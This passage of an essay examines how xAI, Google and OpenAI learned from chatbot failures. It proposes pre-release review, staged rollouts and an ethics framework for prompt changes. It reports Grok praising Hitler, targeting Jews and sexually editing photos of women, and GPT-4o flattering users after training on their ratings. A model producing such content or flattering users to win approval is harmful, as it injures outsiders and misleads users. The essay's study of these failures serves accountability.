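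xAI would be engaging in single-loop learning if it kept rewording Grok's instruction to distrust the media until Grok stopped making embarrassing claims. Asking whether Grok should have such a general instruction at all would be double-loop learning.

Single-loop learning is often enough. If Google's rule lacked an exception for historical scenes, Google could add one without reconsidering whether variety is good. Argyris thought most learning in organisations was single-loop. It falls short when the objectives themselves need examining, or when correcting the error will get somebody into trouble.

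One of his cases was a large newspaper whose top managers competed with each other. Most of them believed a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve this. A year after they introduced both, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were now hidden inside the new system. The managers who had most strongly resisted discussing their rivalry admitted things were no better.

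The newspaper is an example of how a company can add reviews and monitoring without changing why people make bad decisions. If an xAI employee added the February line because they thought the leadership wanted it, a second reviewer with the same belief might have approved it. This is only a suspicion about xAI. Argyris also generalised very broadly from organisations he and his colleagues studied, so his work suggests what to look for at xAI and Google but is not evidence of what happened there.

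Google looks better in light of his point about recognising an error that one can't yet correct. The company kept its chatbot from generating images of people for six months, well past its forecasts of a few weeks. That was embarrassing, but better than restoring a feature that still didn't work.

### Five conditions

Dewey, Popper and Argyris did not draw up a common list, and they would probably have disagreed about parts of one. But their arguments support five conditions for calling a change and its correction an experiment that someone learned from:

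1. **A stated expectation.** Someone says what the change should do. Dewey's predictions and Popper's comparison of expected with actual results both need this.
2. **A sign of failure named in advance.** Someone says what result would count against the change. Otherwise it is easy to explain away whatever happens.
3. **Observations that can separate causes.** The company can tell what the change did and what came from something else. This is what "cut and try" lacks.
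4. **A revision that can reach the aim as well as the wording.** The company is willing to ask whether it wanted the right thing. It may examine the aim and decide to keep it.
5. **A record others can check.** People outside the group that made the change can find its mistakes. Popper thought that rulers who discourage criticism can't find out whether their policies work, and Dewey thought that moral insight comes from other people's demands.

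An expectation is different from a sign of failure, because an edit can do what its author expected and still fail. If xAI expected its July instructions to make Grok less deferential to the press, they succeeded. But Grok also praised Hitler, which was not part of that expectation and which nobody would have accepted in exchange for less deference.

A programmer could meet the first two conditions just by attaching a note to a commit: "This line should make Grok draw on more kinds of sources. Remove it if Grok makes more claims it can't support."

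### How the four episodes do

The marks below cover each episode from the original change to the correction and are based on public information. Where the mark is "Not shown", the company may still have met the condition privately.

| Condition | Gemini, 2024 | Grok, February 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated expectation | Partly: Google explained what users might want, but only after the failure | No: the employee thought the line would help, but nobody has said how | No: xAI gave no purpose for the edit | Partly: Musk had promised to stop Grok "parroting legacy media", but the old lines returned by mistake |
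| Sign of failure named in advance | Not shown: Google has not said what its reviews looked for | No: the reviewers missed the line altogether | No: whoever made the edit bypassed review | Not shown: xAI described its usual tests but not whether it ran them |
| Observations that can separate causes | Partly: Raghavan distinguished two faults, but the relaunch changed several things at once | Partly: Grok's displayed reasoning showed the line at work, but xAI reported no comparison without it | Partly: the replies stopped after xAI restored the prompt, but the Holocaust answer remains unexplained | Partly: xAI removed parts of the instructions to find the cause, but other changes overlapped |
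| Revision that can reach the aim | Partly: Google narrowed where variety should apply, but defended the aim before it had investigated | Partly: xAI disowned the line, but called its system sound | Partly: xAI promised new rules for making edits, but did not discuss how Grok should handle politics | No: xAI restored a similar permission within three days and did not publicly question the aim |
| Record others can check | No: Google published neither the instruction nor its test results | Partly: users extracted the wording and xAI confirmed the edit | Partly: xAI began publishing prompts, but withheld the edit itself | Partly: xAI published commits and quoted the old lines, but not its test results |

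No episode fully meets any of the conditions. The conditions might be too strict, but OpenAI came much closer to meeting them in 2023, as part of ordinary product development, with the image generator DALL·E 3. Before launch, OpenAI scored several ways of rewriting users' requests by how well they produced the behaviour it wanted. It published the scores, along with some of the ways the rewriting had gone wrong.

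"Partly" also covers a wide range of cases. The July record was good enough for reporters to rerun the old prompts and compare the answers, while the February record depended on a chatbot reciting its own instructions. July is also the strongest Grok episode on finding causes, because xAI retested the threads that had produced the bad replies.

The July mark for revising the aim is the most debatable. xAI may have restored the "politically incorrect" permission because its tests had cleared it of causing the antisemitic replies, and keeping an aim after examining it would satisfy the condition. But whether the permission makes Grok's answers more accurate is a separate question, and xAI has not said that it examined it.

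xAI says it never meant to bring back the old July lines, so it is also odd to ask what anybody expected from them. By that account, their return was an accident rather than an experiment. A company can still learn from an accident, depending on what it does next.

### The case for calling it learning

A defender of the companies could say that these conditions describe laboratory work, and that most people learn without a laboratory. The person with the stomach aches had no hypothesis about ice cream and hadn't written down what would count as failure. They noticed a problem, looked for the cause and changed what they did. Dewey thought inquiry normally began this way, so it seems unfair to require a protocol from xAI.

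This is a good argument about how inquiry starts, but a weaker defence of what followed, because the person in the example found the cause and would have noticed if the new ice cream hadn't helped. A company can be excused for not predicting a fault that surprised it, but once it proposes a remedy, it can say what the remedy should achieve and how anyone would know if it didn't.

In May, xAI in effect predicted that compulsory review would stop anyone from making an unapproved change to Grok's prompt. The July failure showed that this remedy was too narrow, because a program could add instructions without anybody editing the prompt. xAI then announced "pre-release processes" for such changes. This is the best evidence of learning at xAI, because the company responded to a weakness that the second failure had exposed in its first remedy.

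It is harder to say how much xAI learned, because the company did not describe the new processes and stopped updating its public prompts four months later.

Defenders can also point out that quick reversal keeps mistakes small. Similarly, Popper valued democracy because it lets voters remove bad rulers without bloodshed, even if they sometimes choose badly. If nobody can foresee what an instruction will do, being able to remove it in minutes may be more useful than discussing it for another week. xAI took about 16 hours to switch off Grok's replies in July, while Google took six months to let users generate pictures of people again.

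Speed does limit the harm, but it has drawbacks. Testing an edit beforehand can seem like a waste of time if the edit is easy to undo. Each fix also adds to what the next person has to understand. Econlib raises this problem against Popper, using the example of American health care, where each reform addressed a real fault but created new ones, and the result was complicated and fragile. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Grok's prompt in July, when xAI added a crude instruction not to "parrot" its context and removed it within days.

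The comparison with health care is too pessimistic in one respect. Econlib borrows a distinction from the writer David Epstein between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate, and "wicked" ones, where it is late or misleading. Prompts are a much kinder learning environment than health systems, because a company can ask the same question under two versions and compare the answers the same afternoon. Public reaction is less reliable, because people share the most absurd answers and then try to produce more, so a company that relies on complaints will get a distorted picture. This distortion is a reason to compare the versions directly, not to avoid small edits.

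A company can quickly remove a faulty instruction from the live product without destroying the evidence, because it can still study a saved copy. xAI did roughly this in July. It announced no such study in February or May, so its quick responses in those months don't show that it learned anything.

### The case against

Critics can reply that a reversal may end the complaints without fixing the problem, and that the company stops looking for the cause once people stop complaining. xAI's line about the death penalty, for example, stopped the most embarrassing answers but didn't fix what caused them.

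Someone could defend this with Dewey's own words. In a later chapter of *Human Nature and Conduct*, he wrote that deliberation begins in "troubled activity" and that its purpose is to resolve the trouble, restore continuity and recover harmony. If Grok is answering normally again and users are content, the inquiry might seem to have succeeded.

But Dewey included redirecting habits in the same list, and he judged a solution by its wider consequences for everyone. Complaints are a poor measure of those consequences because they reflect only what people have noticed. In April 2025 Grok had again stopped naming Musk as a major source of disinformation, and this drew much less attention than the February instruction, although the effect on a user who asked was similar.

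The companies can reasonably answer that stopping the harm should come first. xAI, for example, was right to stop Grok praising Hitler before engineers worked out why it had done so. A company can stop the harm first and still learn from the failure if it uses the time to investigate. After a six-month pause, Google came back with new tests and a new image model, but it did not publish what it had found out about the old instruction. The pause is therefore better evidence that Google worked on the problem than that it understood it.

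A more serious objection, which applies mainly to xAI, is that Musk's displeasure may have taken the place of evidence. In June 2025 he objected to Grok's answer about right-wing violence and promised a fix, and within weeks Grok had instructions to treat media viewpoints as biased. An edit made this way can look like a response to feedback even though the feedback comes from only one person.

Dewey, Popper and Argyris each gave a reason to worry that people in power will lack the information they need. Dewey wrote that people with power tend to assume that what they want is right and are cut off from what others need, so that "the perils of ignorance are added to those of selfishness". Popper thought that even a benevolent dictator would struggle to learn whether his policies worked, because few people would dare to complain. According to Argyris, subordinates who fear blame may withhold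 information from their superiors or doctor it.

These problems can arise without the owner ordering anything. Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in the February edit, but an employee could have made it by guessing at Musk's wishes. By contrast, the former xAI engineer who sued in 2026 alleges that a supervisor defied Musk's wish for proper safety testing. If the engineer is right, Musk was badly informed about his own company, as Popper and Argyris would also predict.

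In Musk's defence, somebody has to decide how a chatbot should behave, and an owner's dissatisfaction is a legitimate place to start. Google's managers made such a decision when they chose variety. Musk's suspicion of a slant also had some basis, since leading chatbots score left of center on political questionnaires. On Dewey's account, complaints and disapproval are evidence, but should not be taken at face value.

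This defence works only if the owner's complaint is treated as a claim that could turn out to be wrong. Dewey called deliberation irrational when people are so fixed on an end that they foresee only the consequences that favour it. Musk did something like this in June when he asked for "politically incorrect" training material, because he specified the conclusion before anyone had checked the facts.

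xAI could have tested the complaint instead. If Musk believed that Grok was repeating the press against the evidence, its staff could have taken a hundred of the answers he disliked, compared them with the best available research and counted the errors. If there were many, an instruction to rely less on newspapers would have been worth trying. Grok's answer about deadly violence would probably have passed, since several studies supported it, and the right response to that particular complaint would have been to leave the answer alone.

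## Review before release and the people exposed to the change

If a count of errors had shown that Grok was repeating press claims that the evidence contradicted, xAI would have had a good reason to draft a new instruction, but it would still have needed to check the instruction's effects before applying it to everyone. A thorough review would include a second person's approval, a fixed set of test questions, tests that try to provoke bad answers, a gradual rollout with a rule for when to stop, and a written report if something went wrong.

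In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were "well substantiated". The example below follows that instruction through each check, using invented test sizes and pass marks.

### One line through five checks

Whoever wrote the line would send a colleague its exact wording, its expected effect and the complete prompt it would join. The server would reject any text the colleague had not approved, because somebody had circumvented xAI's review in May. A careful colleague would ask whether "politically incorrect" covers an unwelcome crime statistic, a slur or a false rumour like those that X users had sent Musk in June. They might also notice that a neighbouring line told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, which left it with fewer sources to substantiate its claims. They could propose narrower wording, such as "Report well-supported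 findings even if some readers will find them offensive, and cite the source."

A reviewer can't tell how the model will respond to an instruction by reading it. A reviewer who shares the writer's politics may see nothing wrong with it, and one who reads only the prompt file will miss any text that another program adds later.

Next, the company would ask 300 fixed questions ten times each, with and without the line. Some questions, such as how many Jews the Nazis murdered, would have settled answers. Others would be politically contested, and the rest would cover subjects like baseball, where the answers shouldn't change. The company would set the pass mark in advance. For example, it could require that the new version make no more false claims than the old one, allowing for chance. This check would probably reveal a political shift like the one The New York Times later measured. It would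 also show whether Grok's new claims were true.

A test that finds no terrible answers could still miss rare ones. If a chatbot gives a terrible answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 answers without a terrible one, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. The 2026 study of Grok's image edits collected about 55,000 conversations a day from X, and about 55 of them would contain a terrible answer at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The real uncertainty is larger, because ten answers to the same question aren't fully independent and survey questions are different from conversations such as a thread of Nazi jokes.

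Hostile testers would write such threads, showing Grok antisemitic memes, making jokes about surnames and asking questions with false premises, to see whether it treated the new permission as a reason to agree. If they had tested the complete text that Grok received on 7 July, including the old line about matching a post's tone, they would have had a good chance of producing something like the "MechaHitler" replies, since ordinary users managed it within a day. If they had tested only the published prompt, they might have found little, since Grok had already run on it for a day or two without any known praise of Hitler. Testers are also few compared with users, and they can't test memes that first appear after release.

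In a staged rollout, the company would apply the line to 1 percent of Grok's replies, then to 5, 25 and 100 percent, with at least a day at each step. The remaining replies would use the old prompt, so any news event would affect both groups. The company needs to write down beforehand a stopping rule that states who can halt the release and on what evidence, because people who want the release will be tempted to dismiss the first bad reply as a fluke. Sufficient evidence might be one confirmed reply praising genocide, or a rate of false claims 50 percent above the old prompt's.

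A small rollout finds common faults but misses rare ones. One percent of 55,000 daily replies is 550, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 replies would appear about once every 18 days at the first step and five or six times a day after full release. The rollout also wouldn't show what happens once a screenshot spreads and thousands of people try to get the same answer.

If the line still caused a failure, the company would write an incident report giving the exact text, the times, the number of bad replies, the cause and the evidence for it. The report would also record what each earlier check had found and why the release went ahead. It would come too late for the people already affected, but the company could add the threads that triggered the failure to its fixed test questions.

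The "politically incorrect" line might have passed all of these checks, perhaps in narrower wording. xAI restored a similar permission on 12 July, and no comparable outbreak followed. Review would have been more likely to stop the 7 July code update, if the testers had used the complete prompt.

### The checks that missed GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through most of these checks. It changed the model's weights rather than its instructions, but a company can test both kinds of change in much the same way. OpenAI describes fixed evaluations, safety tests, hands-on sessions that staff call "vibe checks", and an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users.

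The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The fixed evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. Users in the A/B test liked the new model, but this was weak evidence because people often like being agreed with. The same kind of rating had also helped train the model, so a more flattering model could score better in both training and testing.

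Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day, which left little time to stop it partway. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI edited the system prompt that night before starting the rollback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the incident, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

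Willison (2025) called that first post "relatively thin", but compared the longer one that followed to a good postmortem of a service outage. The praise is deserved, since OpenAI explained why each check had missed the fault and admitted to overriding its testers. But OpenAI didn't say how much more the model flattered people, how many users took part in the A/B test or how many testers had doubts, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

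OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers test some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle ones. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

xAI could easily make the same mistake with Grok. "Politically incorrect" answers might get more likes on X than careful ones, so a rollout judged by engagement could look like a success while Grok's accuracy fell. The stopping rule needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on whether the audience enjoyed the answer, such as the number of false claims that human reviewers find.

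### People who never used the product

ChatGPT's flattery mainly affected people who had chosen to use it, while many of the people Grok harmed were not its users. These included politicians it insulted, Jews whose surnames it treated as a sign of extremism, and women whose photographs it edited to undress them.

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. It calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits, which excludes a bridge of a familiar design. Even a one-sentence change to a popular chatbot's prompt may be experimental in this sense, since xAI evidently didn't know how Grok would respond to the combination of instructions it received on 7 July.

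Van de Poel starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know its effects. Once they know the effects, society may depend on it too much to change it. System prompts mostly avoid the second problem because they remain easy to edit, but the harm they cause can still be permanent.

Van de Poel adapts four principles from medical ethics to decide when such experiments are acceptable, drawing on codes for research with human subjects such as the Nuremberg Code. The result is 16 conditions, paraphrased here.

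| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring that respects privacy<br>3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop<br>4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Deliberate, gradual scaling up<br>6. Flexibility, without becoming locked in to the technology<br>7. No weakening of society's resilience |
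| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefits<br>9. Clear responsibilities for running and stopping the experiment |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Subjects are informed<br>11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve<br>12. Subjects can influence the experiment<br>13. Subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are left out, specially protected or particularly benefited<br>15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits<br>16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated |

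Van de Poel intends these as a framework for argument, not a checklist, and accepts that stronger moral reasons can override any of them.

The harm from a bad instruction is hard to contain on X because Grok's replies are public. If xAI applies a new instruction to 1 percent of replies, Grok may insult fewer people, but anyone can still read each insult. xAI could protect outsiders better by first testing the instruction on saved threads without posting the answers, then leaving private individuals and photographs of people out of the early rollout. Testing on saved threads also helps meet the first condition, since a company shouldn't use the public to learn something it could have learned privately.

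Individual consent can't protect everyone a technology affects. Van de Poel points out that a company may be unable to identify them all, that the risks may be unknown, and that requiring everyone's consent would let any one person veto a technology, however much it benefited others. With Grok, anyone a stranger decides to ask about is at risk. Conditions 10 to 13 are meant to replace individual consent, but they did little for Grok's targets. These people typically had no warning and no say in the change, and closing an account would not have stopped others from making requests about them.

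A regulator could approve xAI's rules for testing and releasing prompt changes, since it would be unreasonable to ask a parliament to approve every sentence in a prompt. xAI could also let anyone exclude their photographs from Grok's image editor. But an opt-out requires potential victims to act, so refusal is the better default for image edits that undress real people.

The benefits and harms were also unfairly distributed. Users got entertainment or blunter answers and xAI got attention, while the people in the posts bore much of the harm. Most of the people targeted in the sexualised image edits appeared to be women. A change to a chatbot's instructions isn't unfair just because it affects outsiders, since they can also benefit, for example when the chatbot corrects a false rumour about them. To judge fairness, a company would have to count errors separately for each group they concern,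 because a change could halve Grok's false claims overall and still double those about Jews.

Reversibility is the hardest condition to meet because xAI can restore a prompt in minutes but can't retrieve a picture that strangers have copied. Where harm can't be undone, Van de Poel would require compensation, and deleting posts or apologising, as xAI did in July 2025, is not compensation. Before releasing a risky feature, a company could commit to removing harmful posts quickly and paying the people it harms, which would also give it a financial reason to test more carefully.

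### Objections to testing

Van de Poel wants companies to tell people about the experiments they are part of. But a company that does so may anger people more than one that changes the product for everyone without testing it. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants on nine subjects, from health care to self-driving cars.

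Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. One group read that the director had the precautions printed on doctors' badges, another that the director put them on posters, and a third that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other as an experiment. The average ratings were 3.93 for badges, 4.35 for posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

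In four experiments in which the researchers coded participants' comments, 18 percent of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about an untested policy made the same complaint, although those descriptions didn't mention consent either.

The explanation is disputed. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) compare the experiment to serving people a dessert chosen at random to contain either dairy or peanuts. If 30 percent can't eat dairy and a different 30 percent can't eat peanuts, 60 percent will object to the random choice, even if no one dislikes experiments. Seven of Meyer and colleagues' topics can be roughly checked this way. The last column shows the sum of the objections to the two policies.

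| Subject | Objected to A | Objected to B | Objected to the test | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
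| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |

In six of the seven cases, objections to the test were below the sum of objections to the two policies, and in the seventh they were almost equal to it. Dislike of the policies could therefore explain these figures, but only if few people objected to both policies. Dietvorst and colleagues used new data to estimate how the same person would rate both policies. The average rating was 3.48 for the tests and 3.44 for each person's less-liked policy, so they found no sign of an aversion to testing.

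Their correction did not cover the hospital and drug scenarios. They think the hospital study was unfair for another reason, because only the experiment shows a director withholding one of two possibly life-saving reminders.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, responded by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, all except the one about self-driving cars, participants rated the test lower on average than the policy they liked less. Forty-four percent ranked the test worst, and 37 percent ranked it best.

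Later studies haven't settled the matter. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis. Only one, an exact repetition of an earlier study, found experiment aversion. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the other six changed so many details at once that nobody can tell which ones mattered.

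For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 percent rated an experiment comparing two options below both options, and 6 to 35 percent rated it above both. Aversion to trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines was among the weakest, perhaps because few people thought experts already knew the answer.

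Some people evidently dislike medical experiments, but this depends on the situation, and none of these studies asked about chatbots. Even a modest risk of protest could tempt a company to skip a test or keep it secret. Governments face a similar temptation. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian agencies found it easier to introduce uncertain programmes on a large scale than to phase them in for study.

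A possible backlash is a poor reason to skip the test. Releasing an untested instruction to everyone exposes more people to the same uncertainty, also without their consent. Heck and colleagues suggest presenting a test as the better alternative to imposing an untested policy on everyone. But the research concerns policies that most people find acceptable, so it doesn't justify testing on strangers whether an image editor will undress them.

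### When a repair can't wait

Review can cause harm by delaying an urgent fix. If engineers had needed a week-long rollout before they could remove the old instructions on 8 July 2025, every extra hour of testing would have meant more antisemitic replies.

A company can avoid this by having different rules for stopping a fault and for adding new text. Returning to an approved version is usually safer than writing a new one, so it needs less checking beforehand. One possible set of rules would be:

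| Change | Before it goes live | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a feature off | One person on duty decides | Incident report |
| Returning to the last complete version that passed review | One person on duty decides | Incident report and a check that the fault has gone |
| New wording in an emergency | A second person approves it after a short test, within about an hour | It expires after three days unless it passes full review |
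| Any other new instruction | Approval, fixed questions, hostile testing and staged rollout | Monitoring, and a report if it fails |

The word "complete" matters because the July failure began when old instructions came back into use. Engineers who restore an old file without checking the model and the other programs that add text may create a combination nobody has tested. Restoring a model also takes longer than restoring a prompt. OpenAI needed about 24 hours, partly to avoid causing new problems. In the meantime, its emergency edit to the system prompt reduced the harm.

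The expiry date would keep a hurried edit from becoming permanent. xAI soon removed its crude instruction not to "parrot" context, but its published procedures did not require it to.

Review might even speed up repairs if it includes a way to suspend a prompt. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes that public bodies keep their prompts in a shared repository, where chosen organisations could block a harmful prompt during a time-limited review. In a simulation with 50 reported problems under each arrangement, the average repair took 30.5 hours with open editing, 11.8 hours when maintainers reviewed changes, and 5.6 hours when organisations could also block a prompt. The problems were synthetic and the times depended on Mushkani's assumptions, so they don't predict what would happen at xAI. The idea is still plausible, because people can agree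 to suspend a prompt before they agree on how to rewrite it.

A company also needs to decide which changes count as new instructions. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosing or retesting a change: new capabilities, a drift in behaviour, or a change to a component of the system. The third could cover a change to a program that adds text to the prompt, even if its programmers consider it an ordinary code update.

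The changes that caused the failures were not urgent, even though the repairs were. Google could have launched Gemini's pictures of people a few weeks later. Nobody has given a reason why the February line protecting Musk and Trump or the May edit about South Africa had to go live at once. Musk had been complaining about Grok's politics since June, so a few more days of testing in July would have done xAI very little harm.
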